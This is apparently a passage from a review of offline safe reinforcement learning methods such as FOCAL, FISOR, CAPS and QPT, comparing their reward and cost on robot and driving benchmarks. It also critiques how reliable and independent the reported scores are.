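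Training with only one of the critics showed the trade-off clearly. In Hopper, the reward critic alone gave a reward of 0.85 and a cost of 0.99, while the cost critic alone gave a reward of 0.15 and a cost of 0.22. Putting more weight on the reward critic helped up to a point, after which the reward fell sharply.

The number of candidates mattered little in the driving task:

| Candidates | 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
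|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Cost | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Hu and colleagues interpret this as an improvement followed by a decline, and attribute the decline to critic errors. But the standard deviations of the rewards, between 0.02 and 0.04, are about as large as the differences, so the data are also consistent with no effect. The single candidate was already good, so the filter had little to improve.

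Other experiments also suggest that a filter depends heavily on its candidates. When Chemingui and colleagues trained the two SAC+BC policies in separate networks, a four-legged running robot's reward was −0.78, compared with 0.89 when the policies shared a network. Both versions stayed within the limit and used the same filtering rule, but the separate policies gave the filter no useful actions to select.

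### FOCAL and the cost of stricter safety

Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 of the 38 tasks, with a limit of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. FOCAL and FISOR were the only methods that met the limit on every task. Both use reachability to decide which states are safe, so comparing them shows how much reward depends on the rest of the method:

| Group | Tasks | FOCAL: reward, cost | FISOR: reward, cost |
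|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 9 | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.33, 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.39, 0.10 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 0.35, 0.70 | 0.36, 0.25 |

FOCAL earned more reward on 16 tasks, less on nine and the same on one. Most of its gains came in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym. On the driving tasks, its cost was almost three times FISOR's for about the same reward.

FOCAL was also more than ten times as fast as FISOR in the timing test described earlier, which could matter on a robot that has to act many times per second. Two methods without a filter, CPQ and COptiDICE, finished the test's 1,000 steps in less than a second but exceeded the cost limit.

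Keswani and colleagues also trained FOCAL's action generator with weighted imitation instead of the usual objective, while keeping the critics and the filter. Weighted imitation gives exponentially more weight to recorded actions with higher estimated values. In two tasks, the cost then varied more during training and exceeded the limit several times. The filter could not fully compensate for a worse generator, partly because the hazard critic accepts some unsafe actions.

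FOCAL is designed to avoid every violation, but the DSRL benchmark tests only the average cost. On one medium-difficulty driving task, FOCAL's normalised cost was 0.94, equivalent to an average cost of 4.7 per episode against a limit of 5. This is safe by the benchmark's standard but well short of zero violations. FOCAL's average cost was zero, to two decimal places, on ten of the 26 tasks.

### How reliable the scores are

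An average over several limits can hide a failure at the strictest one. A policy with normalised costs of 1.7, 0.6 and 0.4 at three limits averages 0.9, so it counts as safe. This probably explains why CAPS (IQL) was safe on 34 tasks in the main comparison but on only 28 at the strictest of the three limits.

Averages over training runs can hide failures too. Each score for FOCAL comes from three runs of 20 episodes each. If three numbers have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, the highest is at least

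$$m+\frac{s}{\sqrt3}.$$

FOCAL's reported means and standard deviations imply that at least one run broke the cost limit, which is scaled to 1, on four of the 26 tasks. In the harder goal task for the car, the mean cost is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 1.10. Since costs cannot be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit, while the other two were close to zero. A designer who trained the agent only once could have got the unsafe run. The main tables for CAPS and QPT give no standard deviations, so readers cannot make the same check.

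Hu and colleagues used test scores to choose which configuration to report. If a method's normalised cost was below 1, they took the configuration with the highest reward, and otherwise they prioritised lowering the cost. This favours configurations that passed by luck. Suppose that episode costs have a standard deviation equal to the limit. The average over 60 episodes then has a standard error of 0.13 on the normalised scale. A policy whose true cost is 1.10 has a 22 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of five such policies passes is 71 per cent. The 60 episodes also come from only three trained policies, so the real uncertainty may be larger. On 13 of the 38 tasks, QPT's reported cost was between 0.90 and 0.99, close enough to the limit for this to matter. Testing the chosen configuration on a separate set of episodes would remove the bias.

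Baseline scores can differ widely between papers. In Hopper, with the same cost limit of 10, Keswani and colleagues report a reward of 0.81 and a cost of 14.96 for BCQ-Lag, while Hu and colleagues report a reward of 0.12 and a cost of 0.97. For CPQ, they report costs of 15.02 and zero, respectively. A Lagrangian baseline can therefore exceed the cost limit in one paper but earn little reward and stay far below the limit in another, depending on its settings and on which run the researchers report.

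Hu and colleagues say they ran the baseline code themselves, but their CarGoal1 results for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE match those of Keswani and colleagues to two decimal places. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so at least some of these numbers probably have a common source. If so, the two papers are not fully independent evidence that the baselines perform poorly.

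The ranking also depends on which tasks are tested. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, FISOR exceeded the limit on five tasks, all among the 12 that Keswani and colleagues left out. FOCAL stayed within the limit on every task they kept, but so did FISOR, and these results do not show how FOCAL would do on the five where FISOR exceeded it.

None of the three papers compares its filter with a shield or with a Lagrangian agent that can measure its own costs. The methods also differ in their networks, training objectives and critics, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to the selection rule alone. A more direct test would give several selection rules the same candidates and critics, then measure the cost of each complete agent on new episodes. QPT's experiment comes closest, but it covers two tasks and compares selection only with taking a single proposed action.
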